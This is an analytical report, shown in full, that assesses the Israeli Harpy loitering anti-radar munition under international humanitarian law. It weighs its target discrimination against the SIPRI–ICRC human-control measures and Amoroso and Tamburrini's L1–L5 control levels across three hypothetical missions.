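This does not show that a Harpy would attack any of them. A seeker has to receive a signal before it can reject it, and it can compare more than frequency. Air-defence and ship radars at similar frequencies may differ in their pulse rates, pulse patterns and scan times. No single feature is certain to separate them. For example, *Tactical radar systems*, a page on a personal website, gives pulse lengths of 0.1 to 5 microseconds for air traffic and marine radars, and a military radar may use the same lengths. A combination of features is much more distinctive.

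An observer who knows little more than a signal's frequency band may be unable to tell an air-defence radar from another source. Mönch, a defence publisher, reported on a researcher who located Patriot radars in the Middle East from the interference they left on Sentinel satellite images. The researcher cautioned that the method could show only that an active battery "or other (C-band) electromagnetic source" was present. Many weather radars also operate in C-band, which runs from 4 to 8 GHz. A Harpy measures the pulses themselves, so it should do much better, but outsiders cannot say by how much because IAI publishes no error rates.

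Even a low error rate can make many of a seeker's matches wrong when civilian radars far outnumber military ones. Suppose a seeker correctly accepts an air-defence radar 95 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts a civilian one 1 per cent of the time. Suppose one air-defence radar and 60 civilian radars are transmitting in mission C, with most of the civilian ones on ships in the port. If the seeker checks each radar once, it will produce on average 0.95 correct matches and 0.6 wrong ones, so only 61 per cent of its matches (0.95 out of 1.55) would be correct.

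| Civilian radars in the area | Chance of wrongly accepting each one | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (mission B) | 1% | 98% |
| 60 (mission C) | 1% | 61% |
| 60 (mission C) | 0.1% | 94% |

These figures are invented, and real errors would probably come in clusters. The seeker would probably either mistake every ship radar of a given model for a target or reject them all. The calculation also assumes that the air-defence radar is transmitting. Airports and ships keep their radars on for safety, but an air-defence crew may keep its radar off for hours to avoid attack. If there is only an even chance that the crew switches its radar on at all, the 61 per cent falls to 44.

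According to Sari, states differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that a target be more likely than not a lawful one, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial. A match that is right 61 per cent of the time would meet Norway's test but would be hard to call reasonably certain. With the 1 per cent error rate, mission B comfortably passes both tests. The same seeker with the same library can therefore be good enough in one area and not in another, so a factory certificate of accuracy would not settle whether a user may rely on it.

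Some radars serve both civilian and military users, such as an air traffic radar that also sends its data to an air-defence headquarters. That military use can make the radar a military objective, but it emits the same pulses whether or not the military connection is active. Destroying it could endanger airliners, and an attacker would have to weigh that harm when judging proportionality. A user who adds this type of radar to the library makes one decision for every radar of that type in the search area, including any that serve only civilians.

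### Three different errors

The table shows three ways a Harpy can hit the wrong thing, and that a better library would mainly help with the first.

| Error | Would a better emitter list prevent it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a civilian radar | Often, if its signal differs measurably from a military one | Keeping the search away from airports and ports |
| Striking a military radar whose surroundings make the attack disproportionate | No | Knowledge of the site, or an operator who can see it and abort |
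| Striking a radar that no longer offers a military advantage | Only if the user learns of the change before launch and removes the entry | A means of recall, or a shorter search |

A strike on a civilian radar might come from a wrong library entry, an overly wide range of signal values, or a civilian radar that closely resembles a military one. Engineers can reduce these risks by recording more signals, narrowing the ranges and testing the seeker against civilian emitters. These measures don't help if a civilian agency and an air force run the same radar model in the same mode. The user then has to leave that model out of the library or keep the Harpy away from the civilian radars.

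An attack can be unlawful even when the Harpy correctly matches a signal to a military radar in its library, if the expected harm to people nearby is excessive. Sari's analysis is less favorable to the Harpy on this point. He argues that an attacker cannot fully judge proportionality until someone or something has chosen a specific target, because the likely harm and the military advantage both depend on the target. With an autonomous weapon, that choice comes after activation.

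He sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send information back to people who make the judgement, make the judgement itself, or be programmed to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. By IAI's description, a Harpy NG can do none of these. It has no published link to an operator, and its seeker cannot detect civilians. The user therefore has to choose an area where no plausible radar site is near enough to civilians for the question to arise. The ICRC's legal position leads to the same restriction. In Sari's summary, it requires the user to judge every possible strike in advance, which is realistic only under tight limits on targets, area and time. Mission A can meet that requirement, but mission C almost certainly cannot.

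A radar can lose its military value if a ceasefire begins, if friendly troops capture it and leave it running, or if the aircraft that the strike was meant to protect have already returned to base. Sari cites the British military manual, under which commanders should keep target lists under review. The user can delete an entry from the weapon's target library or cancel the mission before launch, but can change the library after launch only if their version has a link that allows it.

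Still, an enemy air-defence radar that is transmitting during a war is usually watching for the attacker's aircraft, and destroying it usually helps the attacker. The Harpy also breaks off automatically when a radar stops transmitting, which spares some radars that no longer matter. Critics reasonably worry less about this error than about the other two, although it could be serious if a ceasefire began during a six-hour search.

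### The radar on the school roof

The best-known objection to the Harpy comes from one sentence in Sharkey's 2012 article. He grants that the weapon has a "weak form of discrimination", but says it cannot determine whether a radar "is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school". Later versions of the example add a hospital. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, was calling for a ban on autonomous targeting, and used the Harpy to argue that sorting signals is not enough to satisfy the principle of distinction.

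This is the earliest clear statement of the objection, though Sharkey may have made it before, since a reference list from Scientists for Global Responsibility includes seven other papers by him on the subject, dating from 2007 onwards. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, doesn't mention the Harpy or a roof, but makes the same kind of argument about the BLU-108, an American submunition whose warheads look for hot objects of a certain height. He writes that it would destroy buses, cars and lorries if dropped on a civilian area, so only accurate human targeting keeps it within the law.

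The sentence about the roof can mean two things. If the school has its own radar, perhaps a small weather radar for teaching, the concern is that the Harpy will strike a civilian object. A good library should prevent that in most cases. If an army has put an air-defence radar on the roof, the radar is still a military objective, and the danger is to the children below, whom a library cannot protect. This second case is mainly a problem of proportionality and precautions, although Sharkey presents the example as a failure of distinction.

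An army that sets up a radar on a school is breaking the law, since Additional Protocol I requires parties to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Under the Protocol, however, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. Hospitals have further protection, which they lose only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy and a warning has gone unheeded. The user of a Harpy cannot give that warning if nobody on the user's side knows that the radar is on a hospital.

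A second reply is that HARM's seeker cannot detect the school under the radar either. If this is a reason to reject the Harpy, it seems to be a reason to reject HARM too, which air forces have used for decades. Sari's distinction between the two weapons partly answers this. When a crew fires an anti-radiation missile at a radar it has already found and selected, someone has had a chance to ask what is at that particular site, though the crew may have had only seconds to ask or may not have asked at all. When a Harpy is launched in mission B, there is no particular site to ask about.

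The best reply, which is close to Sharkey's own point about the BLU-108, is that the seeker doesn't need to recognise a school if a person has already made sure there are none in the search area. Schools and hospitals do not move, and they appear on maps. In mission A, a planner can check one site and exclude everything else. In mission B, the planner could mark every school in 2,500 square kilometres and draw the boundary to exclude them, though that would not help with a radar that parks beside a farmhouse. In mission C, the city is inside the boundary, so the reply does not answer the objection.

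The small warhead weakens the objection slightly. With about 15 kg of explosive, a Harpy might destroy a rooftop antenna without bringing down the building. But fragments and falling debris could still kill people in the rooms below or in the playground, and a commander who did not know the building could not assume they would be safe.

### The people beside the radar

The Harpy's target profile covers objects, not people, but people usually work near those objects. The crew of a mobile air-defence radar may sit in a cabin on the same vehicle as the antenna, or in a separate cabin connected by cable some distance away. A strike on the antenna could kill the crew in the first case and spare it in the second, but the Harpy's seeker would receive the same signal in both.

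An attack that is certain to kill six enemy soldiers operating a radar can be lawful even if no one weighed their deaths, whether the weapon is a Harpy or an artillery shell. The soldiers are combatants and therefore lawful targets, and the proportionality rule concerns harm to civilians. A civilian technician repairing the radar does count under that rule, although lawyers disagree about how much weight to give civilians who choose to work at a military site.

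If the soldiers are wounded or want to surrender, the law forbids making them the object of attack. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons which target people could endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, and could violate the ban on giving "no quarter". The Harpy does not target people, so the warning applies to it only indirectly. But if an earlier strike had badly wounded a crew who were now lying beside a radar that was still transmitting, a soldier with binoculars could see that they were out of the fight, while the Harpy would receive the same pulses as before and dive. Lawyers dispute whether wounded soldiers near a lawful target should count in the proportionality judgement, so it is unsettled whether the user had a duty to consider them.

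A radar crew cannot surrender to the Harpy, but if it can still reach the controls, it can stop being a target by switching off the radar, which makes the weapon break off its dive. Soldiers under shellfire have no such protection. With the radar off, however, the crew can no longer defend anyone. The crew must also realise in time that something is coming, which is difficult when the weapon dives from directly overhead.

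In its 2019 report, the ICRC wrote that no autonomous weapon then in use "directly" attacked people without human authorisation. That was a fair description of weapons like the Harpy, but the word "directly" matters because a Harpy aimed at a radar can also kill the people operating it. Boulanin and colleagues see additional ethical concerns when designers or users aim autonomous weapons at people. The Harpy avoids the most troubling version of these concerns because its software contains no description of a human target. The difference is smaller for a soldier in the radar's cabin, since nobody on the other side chose to attack that particular radar or checked who was inside.

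## How does the Harpy fare under the SIPRI–ICRC control measures?

The June 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report by Boulanin and colleagues breaks human control down into practical measures, so a reader can check the Harpy against each one. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants worked through invented but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They varied details such as the target profile, the loitering time and the presence of civilians to see which controls each case needed. The four authors drew their own conclusions, which the 29 experts they thank for taking part do not necessarily share.

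The report never mentions the Harpy, so any verdict on the weapon under this framework must be inferred. The report has no points or pass mark, and it sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. In SIPRI's (2020) announcement of the report, co-author Netta Goussac described the measures as "practical guidance for determining limits". The workshop suggested that no single combination of controls suits every situation, and that a strong control of one kind can make up for a weak one of another. Nobody could therefore judge a Harpy attack by counting the controls present.

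### Two tests and three groups of measures

Boulanin and colleagues set two overall tests. The certainty test requires the user to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the specific place where it is used. The judgement test requires people to exercise judgement and intent in each attack, so that someone remains responsible for the result. To do that, the user needs effective influence over how the weapon functions in that attack.

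A crew that sent a Harpy over an empty desert could pass one test by being certain that no civilian would die, but it would fail the judgement test if nobody had asked whether the radar was worth attacking.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) concluded in the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the law of armed conflict does not specify in general what type and degree of human–machine interaction it requires. Some states and experts think the law regulates only effects, in which case a user who passes the certainty test has done enough. Others think it also requires people to make the judgements themselves.

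The control measures are the means of passing the tests, and they fall into three groups:

- limits on the weapon's parameters, such as its target type, area, duration and effects
- control of the environment of use, mainly by keeping the weapon and civilians apart
- human–machine interaction, which includes supervision, the ability to intervene, and training

Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, and *Operationalising human control*, an article in Grounded Curiosity by the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina, repeats the point. The user of a Harpy makes nearly every decision before launch. The timeline in the 2020 report places mission planning in the deployment phase and starts use only at activation, so a strict reader could conclude that planning doesn't count as control at the point of use and that the Harpy therefore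 fails the requirement.

A more lenient reading fits the rest of the text better. Boulanin and colleagues define users as the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, which includes whoever plans a particular Harpy mission. They also accept preprogrammed limits on area and time. On this reading, planning a specific attack counts as control, but careful engineering and testing during development cannot make up for planning that attack carelessly.

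### The Harpy line by line

The table applies the measures to the weapon itself, independently of any particular mission. "Met" means the published facts satisfy the standard in any mission. "Partly met" means they satisfy only part of the standard, or satisfy it only in some missions.

| Line | Standard in the 2020 report | Known fact about the Harpy | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Military objects, ideally military by nature, and not people | Attacks air-defence radars | Met |
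| Target profile | Narrow enough to leave out civilian objects | Compares signals with a library; no published features or error rates | Unknown |
| Area | A specific area in which the weapon may use force | The user sets a loitering area; IAI has not confirmed that it rules out attacks beyond the edge | Partly met |
| Duration | Strict limits, with other controls to back them if the search is long | Fuel lasts up to nine hours; no published timer | Partly met |
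| Effects | The user knows the type and number of munitions | One small warhead on each Harpy | Met |
| Fail-safe | Automatic stop, self-destruction or return after a malfunction or a breach of limits | The NG has a programmed crash area; nothing published about malfunctions | Partly met |
| Environment | No civilians present, or measures to keep them out | The user can choose an empty area but cannot keep it empty | Partly met |
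| Supervision | Constant awareness of the situation, and time to intervene | No published link to an operator | Not met |
| Deactivation | A person can veto, abort or switch off | No published means of recall | Not met |

The Harpy does best on target type. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes assume that everything matching the target profile is a lawful target, provided the profile covers only military objectives by nature and the user is reasonably certain that this nature will not change while the weapon is operating. Their examples are warships and incoming missiles, and an air-defence radar is similar.

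That assumption also depends on the target profile, which is graded "unknown" because outsiders cannot tell how narrow it is. Other manufacturers have published more. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), the Norwegian firm Kongsberg explains how operators of its Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and infrared models for the target library. Kongsberg also claims that the missile has a close to zero chance of attacking a civilian ship by mistake. Although this is only the manufacturer's word, an assessor can test it. IAI has published no comparable claim about civilian radars.

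SIPRI offers some evidence that the Harpy's attacks are limited to a set area. It describes loitering weapons of this type as flying to a predetermined area in which they are "allowed to engage", which suggests that the boundary limits attacks as well as the orbit. However, the sentence covers several Israeli weapons together, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from IAI about the Harpy would be. According to the same passage, the weapons navigate by GPS coordinates or pre-programmed routes. If an enemy jams or falsifies the GPS signal, the weapon could apply a correctly drawn boundary to the wrong place.

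The Harpy gets "met" for effects because the user knows what warhead each munition carries and how many the battery has launched. A battery that launches all 36 can cause at most 36 explosions. The environment line covers how many people those explosions would harm.

The Harpy only partly meets the fail-safe measure. If a radar switches off, the weapon breaks off its dive but resumes searching, so it does not deactivate in the way Boulanin and colleagues describe. The Harpy NG's crash area comes closer to deactivation because it ends the mission in a place that a person chose. The secondary target has the opposite effect, since the weapon responds to a failed search by starting another attack. No published source explains what a Harpy does if its seeker develops a fault or it strays outside its area.

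Controls on the environment are difficult to apply to any weapon that flies deep into enemy territory. The 2020 report's examples include exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, and physical barriers and warning signs on land. These suit a force that controls the ground or sea around its weapon. IAI advertises the Harpy for opening a corridor "inside enemy airspace", where its user cannot put up physical barriers. The user could issue a public warning, but it would also reach the radar crew. The remaining option is to choose an area that is already empty of civilians and hope that none enter.

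One published source conflicts with the two "not met" verdicts. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that the original Harpy operates fully autonomously but that the Harpy NG also has a mode with a human in the loop. IAI's brochure does not mention this mode. SIPRI describes it for the NG and the Harop together and says it relies on optical and infrared sensors, which other accounts attribute to the Harop but not the NG. SIPRI probably extended the Harop's features to the NG. Even if the NG has this mode, SIPRI says that forces seem to reserve full autonomy for suppressing air defences, which is the Harpy's only role.

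### Missions A, B and C

Verdicts on the weapon alone do not settle whether an attack is acceptable, because the user's choices decide the results for several measures. The following verdicts are also derived.

| Line or test | Mission A | Mission B | Mission C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and duration | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Environment | Met, if someone has checked the site recently | Partly met | Not met |
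| Supervision and deactivation | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Certainty test | Met, on conditions | Not met, but arguable | Not met |
| Judgement test | Met | Partly met | Not met |

Mission C is the easiest to grade. Boulanin and colleagues write that where targets may be among concentrations of civilians and circumstances can change quickly, a user cannot foresee the effects of an attack from planning assumptions alone. The user would have to compensate with tight limits on space and time and live supervision throughout, but in mission C the Harpy searches 2,500 square kilometres for six hours unsupervised. The user also fails the judgement test, because nobody can weigh the harm from a strike without knowing whether it will land beside a passenger terminal or in a field. A planner could move the boundary to leave out the city, the airport and the port, but that would turn mission C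 into a smaller version of mission B.

The control measures are harder to meet in mission B. Boulanin and colleagues require users to be able to supervise and deactivate a weapon whenever there is a clear risk that events will invalidate the planning assumptions. Mission B depends on the situation changing, since its targets are mobile radars that may not have arrived yet. The ICRC has also expressed serious doubts about using autonomous weapons over large areas or for long periods, and mission B involves both.

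"Not met" is the better verdict for mission B, though the case is closer than for mission C. The user would be relying on satellite pictures that get steadily older, and couldn't act on newer ones. However, the area is thinly populated, and the 2020 report sets no numerical limit that the mission exceeds. If recent pictures showed only a handful of farms, the expected harm might be small even after six hours. That is a fair argument against the verdict, and with good enough information it might persuade some assessors.

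On the judgement test, mission B gets "partly met" because the user has deliberately chosen to attack a class of radars in a specific area but has not considered any individual radar. In mission A, the user has picked one radar, studied its site and decided to destroy it. The only things left open are when the strike happens and whether it happens at all.

A user could try to bring mission B within the rules by splitting it into searches as limited as mission A's. The area contains 25 blocks the size of mission A's, and six hours contain 12 half-hour searches, so full coverage would take 25 × 12 = 300 Harpys, more than eight full batteries. Someone would also have to check each block before each launch, and no commander would do all this. The calculation shows that much of the Harpy's military appeal comes from long searches over wide areas, which the 2020 report treats as the main sources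 of unpredictability.

### Could mission A pass without supervision?

Mission A fails two lines outright, so the case for it depends on an exception. Boulanin and colleagues write that, for weapons used against objects, supervision by a person who can intervene "might not be needed in some narrow circumstances", such as an attack in which limits on the weapon and control of its environment already make the user sufficiently certain that protected people and objects are safe. Elsewhere they say that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

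Mission A, a half-hour search for a fixed radar in an uninhabited area, is about as static and predictable as a Harpy mission can be. If it does not qualify, it is hard to think of a Harpy attack that would.

Boulanin and colleagues also write that users would need to combine all three groups of measures "in all foreseeable scenarios", which seems to rule out a mission without human–machine interaction. This is compatible with the statement above because human–machine interaction includes more than live supervision. It also covers training the user and making the weapon's behaviour predictable enough for the user to understand. A trained crew that knows exactly which signals will trigger a Harpy has some control of this kind, even though it cannot contact the weapon.

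Decoys are another difficulty. According to the 2020 report, unsupervised use is safe from a military point of view only where an enemy cannot deploy them. Air-defence units can set up false transmitters, and a Harpy might well dive on one. In mission A this would waste a weapon without endangering civilians, because the whole box is uninhabited. In mission C a decoy could draw a strike into the city.

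The ethical objection is stronger. On the strictest view that Boulanin and colleagues describe, a person must reason about each use of force. That would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those used against unoccupied military targets such as missiles and drones. An air-defence radar usually has a crew. An attack on an unattended radar operated from a control room elsewhere would fit this exception, but mission A does not specify that the radar is unattended.

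Mission A can therefore pass legally if the boundary limits where the Harpy can attack and not just where it orbits, the user can end the search after 30 minutes, and someone has looked at the site shortly before launch. The crew should also launch from as near as is practical to keep that information fresh. IAI's public material does not confirm that the weapon can meet the first two conditions. The pass therefore applies only to a Harpy with those functions, and an assessor would need to see them demonstrated before passing the weapon on sale.

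### Does someone supervise every existing autonomous weapon?

Boulanin and colleagues state that "All existing AWS are operated under direct human supervision." If this were true, the Harpy would be supervised too, and the two "not met" verdicts would be wrong.

The statement conflicts with others close by. Shortly before, the same authors call landmines arguably one of the oldest forms of autonomous weapon and say that supervising them is impossible. A few sentences later, they write that "most loitering munitions" are intended to operate under supervision, which allows that some are not. Their broader claim that every existing autonomous weapon operates under some form of human control is easier to defend, since even a Harpy flies to an area that a person has chosen.

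One of the two studies that the SIPRI–ICRC report cites for this discussion contains a clear exception to its claim about "all existing AWS". That study, published by SIPRI in 2017 and also co-written by Boulanin, identified four loitering weapons in service that could find, track and attack targets in complete autonomy after launch: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, all of them Israeli. It reported an alternative mode with a human in the loop for all of them except the original Harpy.

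The narrower claim about "most loitering munitions" is accurate but of little use in assessing the Harpy. Bode and Watts point out that munitions whose operators must authorise each strike do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons. The Harpy does not require this authorisation, so the good record of those munitions on supervision is not evidence about the Harpy.

The 2020 report correctly describes the general attitude of armed forces. Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack autonomously, and SIPRI found that none of these projects got beyond research and development. Cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting all contributed. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

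Boulanin and colleagues also observe that existing weapons typically attack autonomously only when events move too fast for people, as when a ship defends itself against missiles. This justification seems not to apply to the Harpy, which searches for hours. It may partly apply when a radar transmits only briefly, but short transmissions do not explain why the Harpy has no operator. IAI's Mini Harpy is also meant for such targets, and it gives its operator a camera and a chance to abort. Watts and Bode quote Boaz Levy, then a senior manager at IAI, explaining that the Mini Harpy was built for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time.

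### Is it supervision if nobody can intervene?

The claim that someone supervises all these weapons might still hold if supervision meant only watching. Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways of supervising loitering munitions. In the first, onboard sensors and communications let the user monitor the weapon and intervene. In the second, separate surveillance systems monitor the weapon and its surroundings, and the description does not mention intervention. A drone that filmed mission B from above would seem to fit the second description.

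The SIPRI–ICRC report is stricter when it sets standards than when it describes practice. Under its standards, effective supervisory control requires both constant awareness of the situation and enough time to intervene by overriding the weapon, deactivating it or taking back control. The report's scale of human involvement in choosing targets has the same requirement. Even at the loosest level, where the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, the user can still veto or cancel the attack. The Harpy, as IAI describes it, falls below that level.

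The stricter standard is the right one for grading because supervision is meant to prevent harm when the plan turns out to be wrong. Pictures that nobody can act on would help only with accountability, by making it easier to establish afterwards what had happened and who had known.

Outside surveillance should instead count under control of the environment, as Boulanin and colleagues treat it when they discuss how well a user can observe an area. Even after the first launch, the user can act on it by holding back any Harpys still in their canisters. For example, if a commander plans to launch six at half-hour intervals and surveillance shows people at risk during the third interval, the commander can cancel the remaining launches.

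### Would a data link be enough?

A link with an abort function would change both "not met" verdicts and would probably help mission B more than any other single change. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that people are poor supervisors of automatic systems because their attention fades and they come to trust a machine that is usually right. They cite a commander of American Patriot air-defence missiles who asked how to stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator watching a Harpy circle for six hours would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

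Staffing would be a burden too. The 2020 report reproduces a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee a group of robots safely:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

Murphy and Burke's formula calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. If each Harpy counts as one vehicle with one payload, a single weapon needs three people, a launcher of twelve needs 25, and a full battery of 36 needs 73. Murphy and Burke did not devise the formula for loitering munitions, and an armed force might manage with fewer people. Still, it suggests that one operator with an abort button could provide little real supervision of a dozen Harpys.

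The enemy can also jam the link, and Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for jamming that makes supervision impossible. A weapon sent against air defences is especially likely to be jammed. The designer then has to decide what the Harpy should do when it loses contact. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it keeps searching, the enemy can choose when the user loses the ability to intervene, and the safety of people on the ground again depends on how tight a limit the user set before launch on the target, the area and the time.

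## How do rules that vary with context grade it?

Under the 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report, an assessor must judge which combination of controls is enough for a particular attack. Daniele Amoroso, an international law scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, have tried to turn that judgement into rules. Their 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, matches the level of human control to the mission. They revised the rules in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), which also discusses the Harpy NG.

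Supporters of rules that vary with context think any single standard for all weapons will be either too loose or too strict. If planning an attack always counted as enough control, nobody would have to supervise a weapon after launch, even where civilians are present. If states banned all autonomy, they would have to give up defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells.

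Definitions of autonomous weapons don't separate the Harpy NG from Iron Dome either. The American definition covers both, and a British definition from 2017 covers neither because it requires a machine that understands "higher level intent". Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore ask how much control each use of a weapon needs, whatever people call the weapon.

### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive their rules from three common arguments against autonomous weapons. These are that such weapons would break the law of armed conflict, that nobody would answer for the results, and that a machine should not decide whether a person dies. Each argument gives people a role:

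- The fail-safe actor catches a weapon's errors before they harm civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest calling this the "Petrov condition", after the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.
- The accountability attractor is close enough to the decision for a court to hold that person responsible if the attack is a crime.
- The moral agency enactor makes the decisions that affect people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers.

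People have to fill all three roles in every attack. Suppose that in the fourth hour of mission B a radar parks beside a clinic and switches on, and the Harpy's strike kills patients. Nobody could have acted as a fail-safe, because nobody could contact the weapon. A prosecutor would usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and the commander could reply that the site was empty at launch. Nobody decided that destroying this radar was worth the lives of its crew, either.

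The commander would have less of an excuse in mission C, because the city, the airport and the port were on the map. The case for blaming the commander might therefore be clearer in the more dangerous mission, so being able to hold someone responsible does not make an attack acceptable.

### Levels L1 to L5 and the rules for choosing between them

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted their scale from one by Noel Sharkey, the critic who raised the example of a radar on a school roof. Neither paper assigns a level to any of the weapons in the table, so the levels in the right-hand column are this report's own, based on published descriptions of the weapons.

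| Level | What the person does | Closest IAI weapon |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Harop |
| L2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | Possibly the Harpy with a data link |
| L3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Mini Harpy, when its seeker cues the camera |
| L4 | Supervises, and can override the program and abort | Mini Harpy in autonomous mode, if the operator can abort |
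| L5 | Sets the goals at planning or activation and then has no further part | Original Harpy and Harpy NG |

The rules that set the required level have an "if" part and a "then" part. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part gives the level. For the Harpy, the important rules in the 2019 report are these:

- L1 or L2 is the default. Anything lower needs an exception that states have agreed on for that type of weapon and use.
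- L3 may be enough for deliberate targeting. A person has already chosen the target during planning, and only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful.
- L3 may also be enough in places such as deserts and the high seas, if no civilians are there.
- L4 may be enough for defending occupied sites and vehicles.
- Loitering, machine learning and swarming all push towards L1 or L2, because they make a weapon less predictable.
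- L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control.

Of the three features that reduce predictability, the Harpy clearly has only loitering. Nothing published shows it learning, or several Harpys coordinating their attacks.

The rules are worded differently in different places, which matters in borderline cases. The summary of the 2019 report allows L3 for dynamic targeting if a person confirms that no civilians are present. The main text of that report and the 2021 article instead require L3 for attacks on people, or on targets with people inside, in places without civilians, so that someone can check whether enemy soldiers are wounded or surrendering. A crewed radar in a desert would come under this second rule. The 2019 report also says that loitering should "always" count as a compelling reason for more control, while the 2021 article says only that it should "in principle" favor more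 control.

### The published verdict on the Harpy NG

Amoroso and Tamburrini present the Harpy NG as an "exemplary case" of the ethical and legal issues that existing autonomous weapons raise. They judge the weapon itself unfavourably, contrasting its "problematic" autonomy with that of Iron Dome. However, they do not call the Harpy NG unlawful or say that every use of it would be wrong.

Their two reasons are that the weapon can search for up to nine hours and that it has "limited perceptual-discrimination capacities". They worry most about settings that change quickly, where civilians may suddenly appear or an enemy may move a radar from an empty place to somewhere near a school or hospital. These reasons count heavily against missions B and C but much less against mission A.

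The remark about perception seems to refer to the radar's surroundings, since their examples, like Sharkey's school roof, concern those. They offer no evidence that the seeker confuses one radar with another.

They also use the Harpy NG to show that autonomous weapons can be hard to control even without advanced artificial intelligence. The Harpy's software is simple, but it makes the weapon predictable only in the narrow sense the ICRC described.

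They explain what a commander loses with a test borrowed from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without that order.

One outcome a commander might want is that the Harpy destroys an enemy radar without harming civilians. This cannot happen if the commander never launches, so, assuming a radar transmits, only the first half of the test is in doubt, which is whether launching produces the outcome. In mission A, nearly all the situations that fit the commander's information have one radar on an empty site. In mission B, they include a radar alone on a hill and a radar beside a farmhouse, so the same order produces different results. The commander of mission B therefore controls whether the search happens, but not whether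 civilians die in it.

### How firm is the rule against L5?

The summary of the 2019 report rules out L5 without exception, but the main text makes an exception when limits on area and time are so severe that targeting decisions are "reliably traceable to human operators". Less severe limits are not enough by themselves. The 2021 article repeats this exception in nearly the same words, and its final rules do not mention the Harpy.

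Two examples show how narrow the exception is. In the first, someone fires a salvo of guided missiles at a line of tanks that a person has already identified, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this attack as L1, although each missile selects its own target, which looks like L5. The order is so specific that the choice of targets belongs to the person who fired.

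The second is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. Brimstone cannot loiter, so an operator who fires it without believing that targets are already there risks wasting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a "missing link" between the operator's decision and the target the missile hits. They call the case borderline but decline to recommend it as an exception.

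Missions B and C are further from the exception than Brimstone is. Because the Harpy can wait, its user can launch it without believing that a radar is already in the area.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the history of the Brimstone missile to show that armed forces have doubts too. The first version could only search autonomously, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. This is good evidence that a military user found even limited offensive autonomy unacceptable in that campaign. It is weaker evidence about the Harpy, because insurgents in Afghanistan often moved among civilians, and their vehicles were much harder to tell apart from civilian objects than air-defence radars are.

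### Missions A, B and C

These grades are derived. The Harpy NG operates at L5 in all three missions, so the question is what level each mission requires.

Mission C requires L1 or L2, and the Harpy fails that requirement. None of the exceptions applies, because the mission is offensive, the targets appear during the search, there are civilians inside the boundary, and the Harpy loiters for six hours.

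Mission B also requires L1 or L2, because its area, though thinly populated, may still contain civilians. If a person could confirm that there were no civilians in the 2,500 square kilometres, the summary of the 2019 report might allow L3, though six hours of loitering would count against allowing that. The Harpy fails even if L3 is allowed.

Mission A fits both of the L3 rules, because the user has mapped the target and nobody lives nearby. But L3 still requires a person to approve the attack, which the Harpy does not allow. States have also not agreed on any such exception, so strictly speaking the default of L1 or L2 applies. A strict reader could also argue that even half an hour of loitering requires L1 or L2.

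Mission A is most likely to be allowed under the exception to the ban on L5. The user has chosen one radar and given the Harpy 30 minutes to find it. If no other radar in the box sends a matching signal, the weapon has only one possible target, and the decision is the user's, as with the line of tanks. The attack would then count as L1, which satisfies the default without any agreement between states.

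This argument has two problems. The signal library describes a type of radar, not one particular radar, so a mobile radar of the same type could drive into the box and become the target. The bigger problem is the rule on deliberate targeting, which applies to targets that a person has already chosen and mapped, and still requires someone to confirm that nothing has changed. If choosing the target in advance were enough to make an attack L1, this rule would have no purpose. The exception must therefore cover something narrower than mission A, and the better verdict is that mission A fails.

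A much tighter version might pass if the crew launched from 20 km away and limited the Harpy to five minutes in a 2 by 2 km box, while a scout watched the site until launch. At 120 km/h the flight would take ten minutes, so the whole attack would last fifteen, and the box would be one twenty-fifth the size of mission A's. The user's choice of target would be nearly as specific as in the tank example. But this uses the Harpy as a slow HARM, and few commanders would send a launcher so close to working air defences.

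### Is this stricter than the SIPRI–ICRC measures?

Mission A fails under this framework, but it passed conditionally under the SIPRI–ICRC measures. The two frameworks agree about missions B and C.

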